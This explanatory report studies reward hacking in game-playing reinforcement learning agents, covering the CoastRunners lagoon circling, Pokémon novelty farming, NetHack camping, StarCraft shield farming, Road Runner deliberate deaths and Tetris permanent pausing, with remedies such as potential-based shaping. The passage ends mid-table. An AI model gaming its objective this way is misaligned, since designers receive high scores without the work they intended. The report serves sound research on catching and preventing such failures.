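# Failures of game-playing reinforcement learning agents, from harmless quirks to worrying ones

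## How game-playing agents learn and how their errors can be ranked

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Such agents have beaten top professionals at Go and at the video game Dota 2. They have also, fairly often, scored many points without doing the task their designers intended. One boat-racing agent, for example, outscored human players without finishing the race. Some of these failures were funny and wasted an afternoon. Others went unnoticed for a long time, or involved an agent misleading the people it played with. Nearly all of them arise from ordinary features of the training method.

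### The training loop

When an agent learns a video game, its environment is the game plus the software that runs it, reads the agent's actions and assigns reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and picks an action, such as a button press. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, which is a single number and very often zero. This cycle repeats until the game ends. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on an observation. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability.

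An agent learns by changing its policy. Early in training it acts more or less at random. One family of algorithms plays a batch of games and then adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable. Another trains the network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent then mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. Both keep some randomness in the agent's choices, since an agent that only repeats its best-known action never finds out whether a different one works better. In the basic form of the method, nobody shows the agent a correct move. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. The agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so its early habits shape the experience it learns from later.

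Training pushes up the return, which is the sum of rewards over a game, usually with later rewards counted for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a race lasts three steps. A policy that heads straight for the finish earns 0, 0 and 3, for a return of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. A policy that picks up a coin worth 1 on every step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Both collect 3 points, yet training favours the coins. Now suppose the coins reappear as fast as the agent takes them, and the game continues until the agent crosses the finish line. Collecting coins forever then has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the reward for finishing would have to exceed about 12.3 before racing became the better policy. The learning algorithm has made no mistake in this example. The designer wanted the agent to win the race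 but chose rewards that give a higher return for collecting coins, and the training loop contains no other information about what the designer wanted.

### Why researchers use games, and what they reward

Games take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that games also exercise perception, planning, navigation and reasoning about other players. An agent can lose a million times without hurting anyone. Most games also have a score, so researchers don't have to invent a reward.

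That score was designed for people, though, who bring background knowledge to the game. A human player of a racing game understands that the race matters more than the bonus points along the track, but an agent has only the total score to learn from.

Rewarding an agent only for the real goal can fail when the agent almost never reaches it. To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player must reach the bottom of a large dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Software can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would get zero reward in game after game and have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the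 early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there, making little progress towards the amulet.

The designers' intended goal, whether or not they wrote it down, was for the agent to win NetHack. They trained it instead on a proxy objective, the score, which they could measure. The result is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among people who play NetHack to win, a high score probably goes with progress. But training an agent to maximize score also rewards ways of scoring that have nothing to do with progress, which weakens the correlation.

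When even the score gives too little feedback, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice known as reward shaping. Shaping makes hard tasks learnable, but Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that it can change which policy is best unless the added rewards are "potential-based". This means that the designer assigns every state of the game a value Φ and gives a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) for each move. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop cancel, so an agent gains no extra reward by going in circles. The reappearing coins in the example above are not potential-based, because the agent earns them again on each lap. Neither are the points in many commercial games, whose makers had no reason to consider this.

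In most games nobody can measure the gap between proxy and intention, because nobody has a formula for the intention. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built tiny worlds that did have such a formula. Each world has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a performance function, which it never sees and which scores what the researchers wanted. In one world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks its way. Taking the shorter route pushes the box where the agent cannot retrieve it. The reward function ignores the box, but the performance function subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Two standard algorithms of the time learned to collect the visible reward quite well in these worlds, but did badly on the hidden measure wherever the two differed. Leike and colleagues concede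 that judging an agent by a measure it never sees can be called unfair, but reply that safety-critical situations in the real world are likely to be unfair in the same way.

### Three sources of error

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. "Reward hacking" is a common synonym. The term covers two defects that need different fixes.

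One source of failure is a flawed reward. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. The simulation worked as designed, and the only fix was to define a stacked block more accurately in the reward.

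The other cause is a flawed environment. The reward may be reasonable, but the agent earns it through a bug or an omission in the software. A simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulated physics allowed. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter beyond buggy simulators. They trace the problem to assumptions about the world that the designer never thought to state, which designers also make outside simulators. The line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues admit. A designer can often stop the same exploit either by fixing the bug or by subtracting reward whenever the agent uses it.

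Whether specification gaming counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Someone who only wants to know how good a learning algorithm is can take the flipped block as encouraging, since the algorithm found an efficient solution to the problem as posed. For someone who wants the blocks stacked, it is a failure. Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

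The remaining source of error is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is sound but the agent still learns to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a small grid game. The agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and then tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games, trained agents often destroy all the monsters, after which shields are useless. The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, far more than an agent trained on 200-step games did. "Collect shields and apples" and "collect apples, and shields while there are monsters" had produced much the same results in the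 short games, so training did little to favour one over the other. Which of two such policies an agent learns depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random numbers with which training starts. Training on games of 100 steps, long enough to include some stretches without monsters, was enough to fix the problem.

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only when the agent, in new conditions, is still capable of the intended task but behaves in a way that fits some other goal and not the intended one. An agent that freezes or moves erratically when the game changes does not qualify, because it has lost its skill. That kind of failure usually does less damage than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the definition does not require the network to represent a goal or have desires.

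The agent's training games help to distinguish these sources of failure. If a designer objects to what the agent does in a high-scoring training game, the reward or the environment is at fault. If every training game looks fine and the trouble begins only when conditions change, misgeneralisation is the more likely explanation. Both problems can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a case in which designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

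### Where the record comes from

For decades these stories circulated mostly by word of mouth. Researchers fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published the result they had originally wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) was the first large attempt to write the stories down. Digital evolution copies programs with random changes and keeps those that do best on a "fitness function", which has the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. The organisers called for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, from more than 50 researchers. In a well-known case from the field, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures in 1994 for the speed of their centre of mass, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of learning to walk.

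Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 with 30 entries, and it had grown to around 60 two years later. Any one loophole looks easy to close once somebody has pointed it out, but a list this long makes it harder to believe that closing them one by one will eventually leave none.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, widens the search from evolution to all of machine learning. It contains 26 first-hand accounts, 16 newly documented and 10 drawn from interviews, papers and blog posts. Several are successes, such as a famous move in Go that no expert had expected. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its five organisers, so the people behind the three collections overlap. All three collections depend on what researchers chose to send in.

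### Four levels of severity

The collections sort their cases mainly by cause or by field. That helps researchers who want to avoid a particular mistake, but it puts harmless oddities next to alarming failures. This report uses its own ranking, based on how much harm each failure did and how hard it was to notice.

| Level | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quirk | Did the failure cost little, and did a quick change end it? |
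| 2 | Visible failure | Did the task stay undone, in a way that anyone watching could see? |
| 3 | Hidden failure | Did the agent look successful until someone read the logs, changed the game or attacked the agent? |
| 4 | Deception or deliberate rule-breaking | Did the agent deceive another party, or break a rule that it can itself state? |

Detection matters so much because it determines what a team does next. A team will not release an agent it sees driving in circles, but if the score is excellent and the team has no reason to look further, it may publish the result or build on it.

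Applying Level 4 does not require knowing what goes on inside the agent. Deception here means that the agent's moves or messages leave someone else with a false belief, in a way the designers did not want. Bluffing in poker does not count, because playing poker well requires it. In practice, the clause about rules applies to language models, which can recite the rules of chess when asked and can therefore break them in a sense that an Atari agent reading pixels cannot.

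The source of an error does not determine how serious it is. A flawed reward can lead to deception or only to a harmless quirk, depending on the agent and who it is playing against.

A case can also belong to two levels. The NetHack agents that camped near the dungeon entrance are a visible failure to anyone who knows the game and watches for ten minutes, but a hidden one to someone who sees only the competition's score table.

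## The Pokémon agent that stopped to watch flowers

In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, the player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon, trains them in battles and uses them to beat local champions known as gym leaders. In a popular 2023 video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*, the programmer Peter Whidden showed an agent learning the opening of this game. The agent saw the screen and pressed buttons, as a person would. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden ran 40 practice games at once, and the software completed each game's two hours of play in about six minutes.

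The game gives little feedback early on. Skilled human players needed about 5,400 button presses on average to beat Brock, the first gym leader, according to tests reported in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Whidden co-wrote. An agent pressing buttons at random would almost never get that far. Whidden therefore began by rewarding the agent for seeing new screens, hoping this would lead it to explore the map.

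### The novelty test

Whidden explained the test in an account for Dharna and colleagues. At each step, the software shrank the current screen to a small image and searched a store of earlier images for close matches. If it found none within a set threshold, it rewarded the agent and stored the new image. Otherwise, the agent earned nothing.

At first this worked well. The agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about.

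To see why, suppose the software shrinks each screen to four pixels with brightness from 0 to 10, and measures the distance between two screens by adding up the differences between their pixels. The store holds one view of the town, (3, 3, 6, 6). The agent stands still for three steps and then walks to a new area.

| What happens | Screen | Distance to nearest stored screen (threshold 1) | Reward? | Distance to nearest stored screen (threshold 5) | Reward? |
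|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flower opens | (3, 3, 6, 8) | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| A wave rises | (5, 3, 6, 8) | 2 | Yes | 4 | No |
| The wave falls, a man walks by | (3, 5, 6, 8) | 2 | Yes | 4 | No |
| The agent reaches a new area | (9, 8, 1, 2) | 20 | Yes | 20 | Yes |

With a threshold of 1, the agent collects three rewards without moving and only one for the journey. Raising the threshold to 5 makes the animated screens all count as the view already stored, so only the journey earns a reward. Whidden also raised his threshold, after which the moving water and flowers stopped earning repeated rewards and the agent set off across the map.

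A single spot can produce a very large number of "new" screens because the animations combine. If the water and the flowers each had four frames, and two walkers could each stand in 30 places, one view would have 4 × 4 × 30 × 30 = 14,400 versions. An agent can collect these without skill, while reaching the next town takes a long run of correct moves.

This is a Level 1 failure. It wasted some training time, but Whidden could see it by looking at where the agent was stuck, and changing one number fixed it. With a higher threshold, though, two different places that look alike may count as one. The agent later got deep into Mt. Moon, a cave whose passages look much the same, but never reached the other side, perhaps partly because so few screens looked new. A second version in Whidden's code repository, *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, drops the image comparison and rewards the agent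 for reaching new map coordinates. With that and some other changes, the agent reaches Cerulean City, beyond the cave.

An agent can't earn a reward for new coordinates by watching the screen flicker, but the size of the reward still matters. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent 0.005 for each new coordinate in a game, along with larger rewards for other kinds of progress. Without the coordinate reward, the agent reached none of their milestones and visited an average of 35 coordinates per game, compared with about 4,300 for the standard agent. With a coordinate reward ten times as large, it beat Brock in only 4% of games. When they also fixed the length of each game at 81,920 steps, the agent reached Cerulean City, but it avoided battles and menus to spend its steps on new coordinates.

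### Trouble at the Pokémon Center

Whidden's agent had a second quirk, which came from a different reward. When the agent earned points only for new screens, it ran away from every battle, so Whidden added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in its party, the small team that a player carries. The agent then began to fight and catch Pokémon. But it also deposited several Pokémon using a computer in a Pokémon Center, a building in towns where players can heal their team and store spare Pokémon, and the party's total level dropped sharply.

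If a party has levels 12, 8 and 6, for instance, storing the second Pokémon cuts the total from 26 to 18, and the agent loses in one step what it took many battles to gain. GamesRadar reports that the agent then avoided Pokémon Centers altogether, and so stopped healing its team, until Whidden changed the reward again. Ordinary trial-and-error learning is enough to explain this behavior, which the video covers in a chapter titled "PC Trauma". Visits to the Center had come before a large loss, so training made visits less likely. An agent that stays away also gets no experience of the benefits of healing, which might have corrected the habit.

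The same reward had a sillier effect near Mt. Moon, where a salesman offers an overpriced Magikarp, a nearly useless fish. Buying it adds five levels to the party at once, so the agent bought it more than 10,000 times during training.

Rewarding the agent for healing caused another problem. When Pleines and colleagues did this, an agent that started with the plant-like Bulbasaur learned to fight wild bats in Mt. Moon almost endlessly. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, the bats have one that drains it back, and every recovery earned a reward. This agent healed about 400 times per game, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and never reached Cerulean City. Without the healing reward, the Bulbasaur agent got there in 26% of games. But most of the other agents did worse without it, because they stopped visiting Pokémon Centers and had to walk all the way from their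 home town after each defeat.

### The noisy TV

Flower-watching is an example of the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably, such as a television showing static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for their prediction errors and soon had problems in random environments.

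In that approach, usually called curiosity, the agent has a second network that predicts what it will observe after each action. The reward is the size of the error:

reward = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

The second network keeps learning, so familiar places become predictable and the agent stops getting reward for visiting them. But random events stay unpredictable. Suppose a screen turns black (0) or white (1) with equal chance. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, however long the network trains. The agent therefore keeps getting a reward of 0.25 for watching the screen, whereas it soon gets none for watching a door that always opens.

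Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test of curiosity as an agent's only reward in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score or any signal that a game had ended. The second network predicted a condensed description of the next screen instead of its pixels, to keep the task manageable. One version learned its descriptions by working out which action the agent had just taken, so the descriptions should favour things the agent can affect. Agents using this version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

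Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players towards new things, so novelty and score often rise together. Dying also sends the agent back to a start it can already predict, so it has a reason to survive even without a penalty for death. In a few games, though, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

They saw no noisy-TV effect in these games, so they built a test for it. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and received a single reward at the end. With only that reward, it never found the goal in any trial, but with curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The test also exposed a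 weakness in descriptions that favour what the agent can affect, because the agent controlled when the channel changed and so the random pictures counted as its own doing.

Later the same year, Burda and three colleagues tried a different novelty signal in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their agent's second network is trained to reproduce another network's output for the current screen, rather than to predict the future. The other network's settings are random and never change. The second network does well on kinds of screen it has often trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Chance events between one screen and the next no longer add to the error by themselves.

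In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, this agent would first collect all the rewards it could reliably get. Then it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The paper's tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they are rare in the agent's experience and remain novel for longer. Rarity alone can be enough to keep an agent returning to something unhelpful, even something like the skull, which is not random the way static is.

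### Attempts at a remedy

Schmidhuber's own solution, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making prediction errors. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent should soon stop being rewarded for watching it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which develops this idea, compares the two rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells show a new random pattern on every visit, and the other half can be learned. After 35,000 steps, an agent using the original error-based reward still had an average prediction error of 7.1 on the learnable half. A perfect predictor would make about the same error on the random half, so the agent had learned almost nothing. With the improvement-based reward, the error on the learnable half was 2.9.

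Other methods try to separate what is random from what the agent hasn't learned yet. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* has the agent estimate how much of its prediction error could never be removed by learning, and leaves that part out of the reward. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead trains the network to describe neighbouring frames as similarly as possible, so the pictures in a random stream all get nearly the same average description, which is easy to predict.

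*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) keeps the same prediction error but rewards the agent for changes in it, using the potential-based form described earlier. Φ is the prediction error, and the agent receives γΦ(next) − Φ(current). The agent gets a bonus when it turns towards the television, because the error rises, and loses that bonus when it turns away. If the error stays at 10 while the agent watches and γ is 0.99, each further step of watching gives a reward of 9.9 − 10 = −0.1.

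None of these methods identifies which new things matter to the game. Whidden's switch to map coordinates did, because a person had decided that novelty should mean new places. Dharna and colleagues argue that the agent in Whidden's first version would not have been distracted by the animation if it had seen only "flowers here" instead of the exact pixels, but that it might have found another source of novelty among the things it could still see. A person can easily spot moving flowers, but they expect such distractions to become harder to identify in more complex tasks.

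### Strange moves that were not mistakes

Some odd behaviour turns out to be good play. Whidden noticed that the agent always took the same seemingly pointless route from its home town to its first wild Pokémon. The game's random events depend on the player's button presses, and the presses along this route guaranteed a catch with the first ball thrown. People who compete to finish games quickly use the same trick.

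A better-known example comes from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins, and a win by one point counts as much as a win by fifty. According to Hasegawa-Johnson's university lecture slides, *Reward Hacking*, most observers thought AlphaGo's move 167 in the second game was a mistake. Later analysis suggested that the move had greatly raised the chance of a very narrow win. The professional player An Younggil proposed reading such slack-looking moves as "a declaration of victory".

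Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and is choosing between two moves. The first gives a 99% chance of winning by one point, and the second a 97% chance of winning by twenty. Suppose also that any loss would be by one point.

| Move | Average result if a win counts 1 and a loss 0 | Average result if the margin counts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 0.99 | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98 points |
| Ambitious move | 0.97 | 0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 1 = 19.37 points |

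AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, so it would choose the safe move, while a program that maximised its margin would choose the ambitious one and lose three times as often. The safe move gives away 19 points, so it looks like a blunder to spectators who judge a position by the size of the lead. Here the spectators, rather than AlphaGo, were relying on a proxy for winning.

The safe move is better only if the program's estimates are right. If that move's true chance of winning were 95% instead of 99%, the ambitious move would be better. Superhuman Go programs do badly misevaluate some unusual positions.

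## The boat-racing agent that never finished the race

After Whidden changed one number, his agent left the flowers and went on with the game. A better-known agent never did its task. It drove a boat in CoastRunners, a racing game that OpenAI ran through Universe, its software for measuring and training agents. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

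Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that players with high scores would also finish the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

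This is a Level 2 failure, because anyone who watches for a minute can see that the boat isn't racing, but someone who read only the benchmark's scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* classifies the case as a specification failure and names OpenAI as both the developer and the harmed party.

### When circling pays better than racing

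Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the boat earns 60 points each time it circles the lagoon, which takes ten seconds. If it raced instead, it would hit more targets and earn 100 points every ten seconds, but the game would end when it crossed the finish line after 50 seconds, leaving it with 500 points. The total from circling depends on the game's time limit, and is higher than 500 if the limit is at least 90 seconds.

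| Time limit | Points for racing | Points for circling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 500 | 300 |
| 80 seconds | 500 | 480 |
| 90 seconds | 500 | 540 |
| 200 seconds | 500 | 1,200 |

Racing earns points faster while it lasts, but circling overtakes it when the game runs for 90 seconds or more.

The discount factor matters too. Suppose there is no time limit, and γ is the discount for each ten-second stretch. The two returns are then:

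racing = 100(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) = 100(1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

circling = 60(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 60/(1 − γ)

Circling is worth more than racing when γ is above about 0.83 (γ⁵ > 0.4). At γ = 0.7, racing is worth 277 and circling 200, while at γ = 0.9, racing is worth 410 and circling 600. A designer could therefore make the boat race by choosing a low γ, but the agent would then also neglect any other rewards in the game that take a long time to arrive.

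In the 200-second game, a bonus for finishing would have to exceed 700 points to make racing the better policy, and a designer who had never noticed the lagoon could not have known that. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had no lagoon. A designer could not have found the problem by reading the scoring rule alone.

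OpenAI's post suggests three other remedies without testing them. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could judge the agent's games, and Clark and Amodei think that even a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. But they warn that an agent trained on many racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor mistake even when the stakes are higher.

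### Paying for progress

An obvious repair is to reward the boat for moving along the course, but this kind of reward shaping can also make an agent go in circles if done carelessly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

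Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a bicycle riding to a goal, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. With no time limit or discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth will eventually earn more than one that rides to the goal.

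The slides present a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It is the potential-based bonus described earlier, which for a move from state s to the next state s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The value Φ(s), called the potential of s, works like height on a hill. The agent earns a bonus for climbing and pays it back on the way down. If the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, and γ is 1, its bonuses are:

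[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Over a loop of any length, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses cancel. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it would without bonuses.

With discounting, a similar cancellation happens over the whole game. The bonuses from n moves add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, and if the game ends, the designer can make it zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(first state), which shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

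Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing more about the game, any added bonus that is not potential-based may make a worse policy earn the most reward. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to such bonuses. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, however, is harmless.

Potential-based bonuses can help an agent find the best policy sooner. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if each state's potential were the best return the agent could get from there. Designers don't know that return, but they can estimate it. In one of Ng and colleagues' test worlds, an agent crossed a grid, receiving a reward of −1 for each move, and it moved in the intended direction only about 80% of the time. As their estimate, they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

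Despite this guarantee, potential-based bonuses have not become standard practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack it.

These bonuses would not have fixed the boat race either. Suppose a designer sets the potential to the distance covered along the course. A boat that circles the lagoon ends each lap where it began, so its bonuses cancel, but it still collects 60 points from the targets. In the 200-second game, circling still beats racing by 700 points. Ng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that circling stays ahead, because the bonuses preserve the best policy even when it isn't the one the designer wanted. To get a race, the designer has to change the score itself, for instance by awarding points for each target only once, so that circling earns just 60 points in the whole game.

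### Shields that grow back

A similar loop appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the other side. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) states the goal as winning as many battles as possible. By default, though, the agents earn reward for damaging and killing enemies as well as for winning.

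Some enemies belong to the Protoss, a race whose units have shields that an attacker must wear down before it can injure them. The shields can regenerate if the attacks stop. In an account for Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan describes agents that could have killed Protoss units but repeatedly let their shields recover and then shot at them again.

*Shapley Machine* (2025) lists the rewards in one version of the benchmark as 10 points for a kill and 200 for victory, on top of the points for damage, so killing the last enemy is worth 210 points plus the final damage. If that enemy's shield regrew by 50 points at a time (an invented figure), the team would earn more than that from five rounds of waiting and shooting. The team could also collect both rewards by farming the shield for most of the battle and killing the enemy just before time runs out. Raising the reward for victory would therefore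 not necessarily end the farming, although discounting and the danger of being shot both discourage delay.

Two features of the benchmark could expose this behaviour. Samvelyan and colleagues judge agents by the share of test battles they win, and a battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat. The software also rescales the reward so that a whole battle should earn at most 20, but *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of the benchmark, warns that regrowing health and shields can push the total higher. A total well above 20 is a reason to watch the recording. After the researchers closed this loophole, their agents found a way to leave the battlefield.

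### Staying upstairs in NetHack

The NetHack agents that camped near the dungeon entrance were entries in a competition whose ranking also rewarded caution. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues explain in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) that the organisers ranked entries first by the number of games won and then by median score. None of the 631 submissions came close to winning a game, so median score decided the order.

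Ranking agents by median score favours safe play. Suppose a bold agent dies early with 500 points in 60% of its games and scores 30,000 in the rest, while a cautious one scores 2,000 every time. The bold agent has the higher average, 12,300, but ranks lower because its median is only 500. The organisers also made every entry play a rotating set of characters, including weak ones such as the Tourist and the Healer. Hambro and colleagues found that some entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. This probably contributed to a very high number of deaths from starvation, because a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

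People wrote some of the camping behavior by hand, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as something the agents learned. The top three entries were all conventional programs without neural networks. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. This was partly sensible preparation, but it was also a choice by programmers trying to do well on the same imperfect measure as the learning agents.

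That measure is somewhat related to winning. In a sample of 20,000 games won by people, the average score was about 7 million, whereas AutoAscend's median was 5,300. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with a low score as an extra challenge. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software, questioned whether rewarding the score was enough to train an agent to solve the game. Researchers still use the score as a reward. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on it but also reports a separate measure of progress.

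### Dying on purpose, and refusing to lose

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that scores points by eating seed and knocking out the Coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had found. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment in Level 1 so that it has to repeat part of the level. It scores more by repeating that part than by playing Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

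Better learning could have ended the Road Runner exploit but not the boat's circling, because no boat could match the lagoon score by completing the course normally. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner exploit a local optimum, meaning a policy that beats all similar policies but not all possible ones. An agent that stopped dying would at first score less, because it would play Level 2 badly, and it would have to get through that period to discover that it could do better.

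Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths directly. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked moves that were about to get it killed on Level 1. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate that person's decisions and take over the blocking. Deaths stayed rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent found another way to get killed. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote. The blocking network had presumably seen too little of that part of the screen to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training examples and retrained it, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

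A program by Tom Murphy did the opposite and kept a game from ending. It didn't learn by trial and error. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains that the program first examined a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game and noted which numbers in the console's memory tended to go up. It treated rises in those numbers as signs of winning. It then tried many sequences of button presses in a simulated console, where it could return to a saved moment, and chose the ones that raised the numbers most.

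In Tetris, the player arranges falling blocks into complete lines, which then disappear. The game gives a few points for each block that lands, and Murphy suspects that this is why the program piled up blocks as quickly as it could. It never completed a line. When the next block was about to end the game, the program pressed pause and left the game paused. It could press pause because Murphy had used the button in his recording to get through the menus.

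The program's objective didn't penalize waiting, so the program rated a permanent pause above a certain loss. Pausing was somewhat useful in Bubble Bobble, where the program paused for about a thousand frames while it searched for a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy disliked banning the button and suggested letting the program do nothing for a turn instead. That might have helped in Bubble Bobble, but in Tetris the blocks fall whether or not the player acts.

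### Games built to mislead

In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues built four small games that deliberately mislead learning agents, as Road Runner does by accident. In each game, early rewards lead agents away from the best policy. The highest-scoring policy is the one the designers wanted, but it is hard to find.

For each environment, they used A2C, a widely used learning algorithm, to train five agents from different random starting points for five million frames each. The agents' only input was the screen. They compared the agents with six planning programs, which were not trained but could simulate the results of their moves. The planners had 40 milliseconds to choose each move, so they could not look far ahead. Each program played each game about 150 times.

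| Game | The trap | Average score, A2C | Average score, best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
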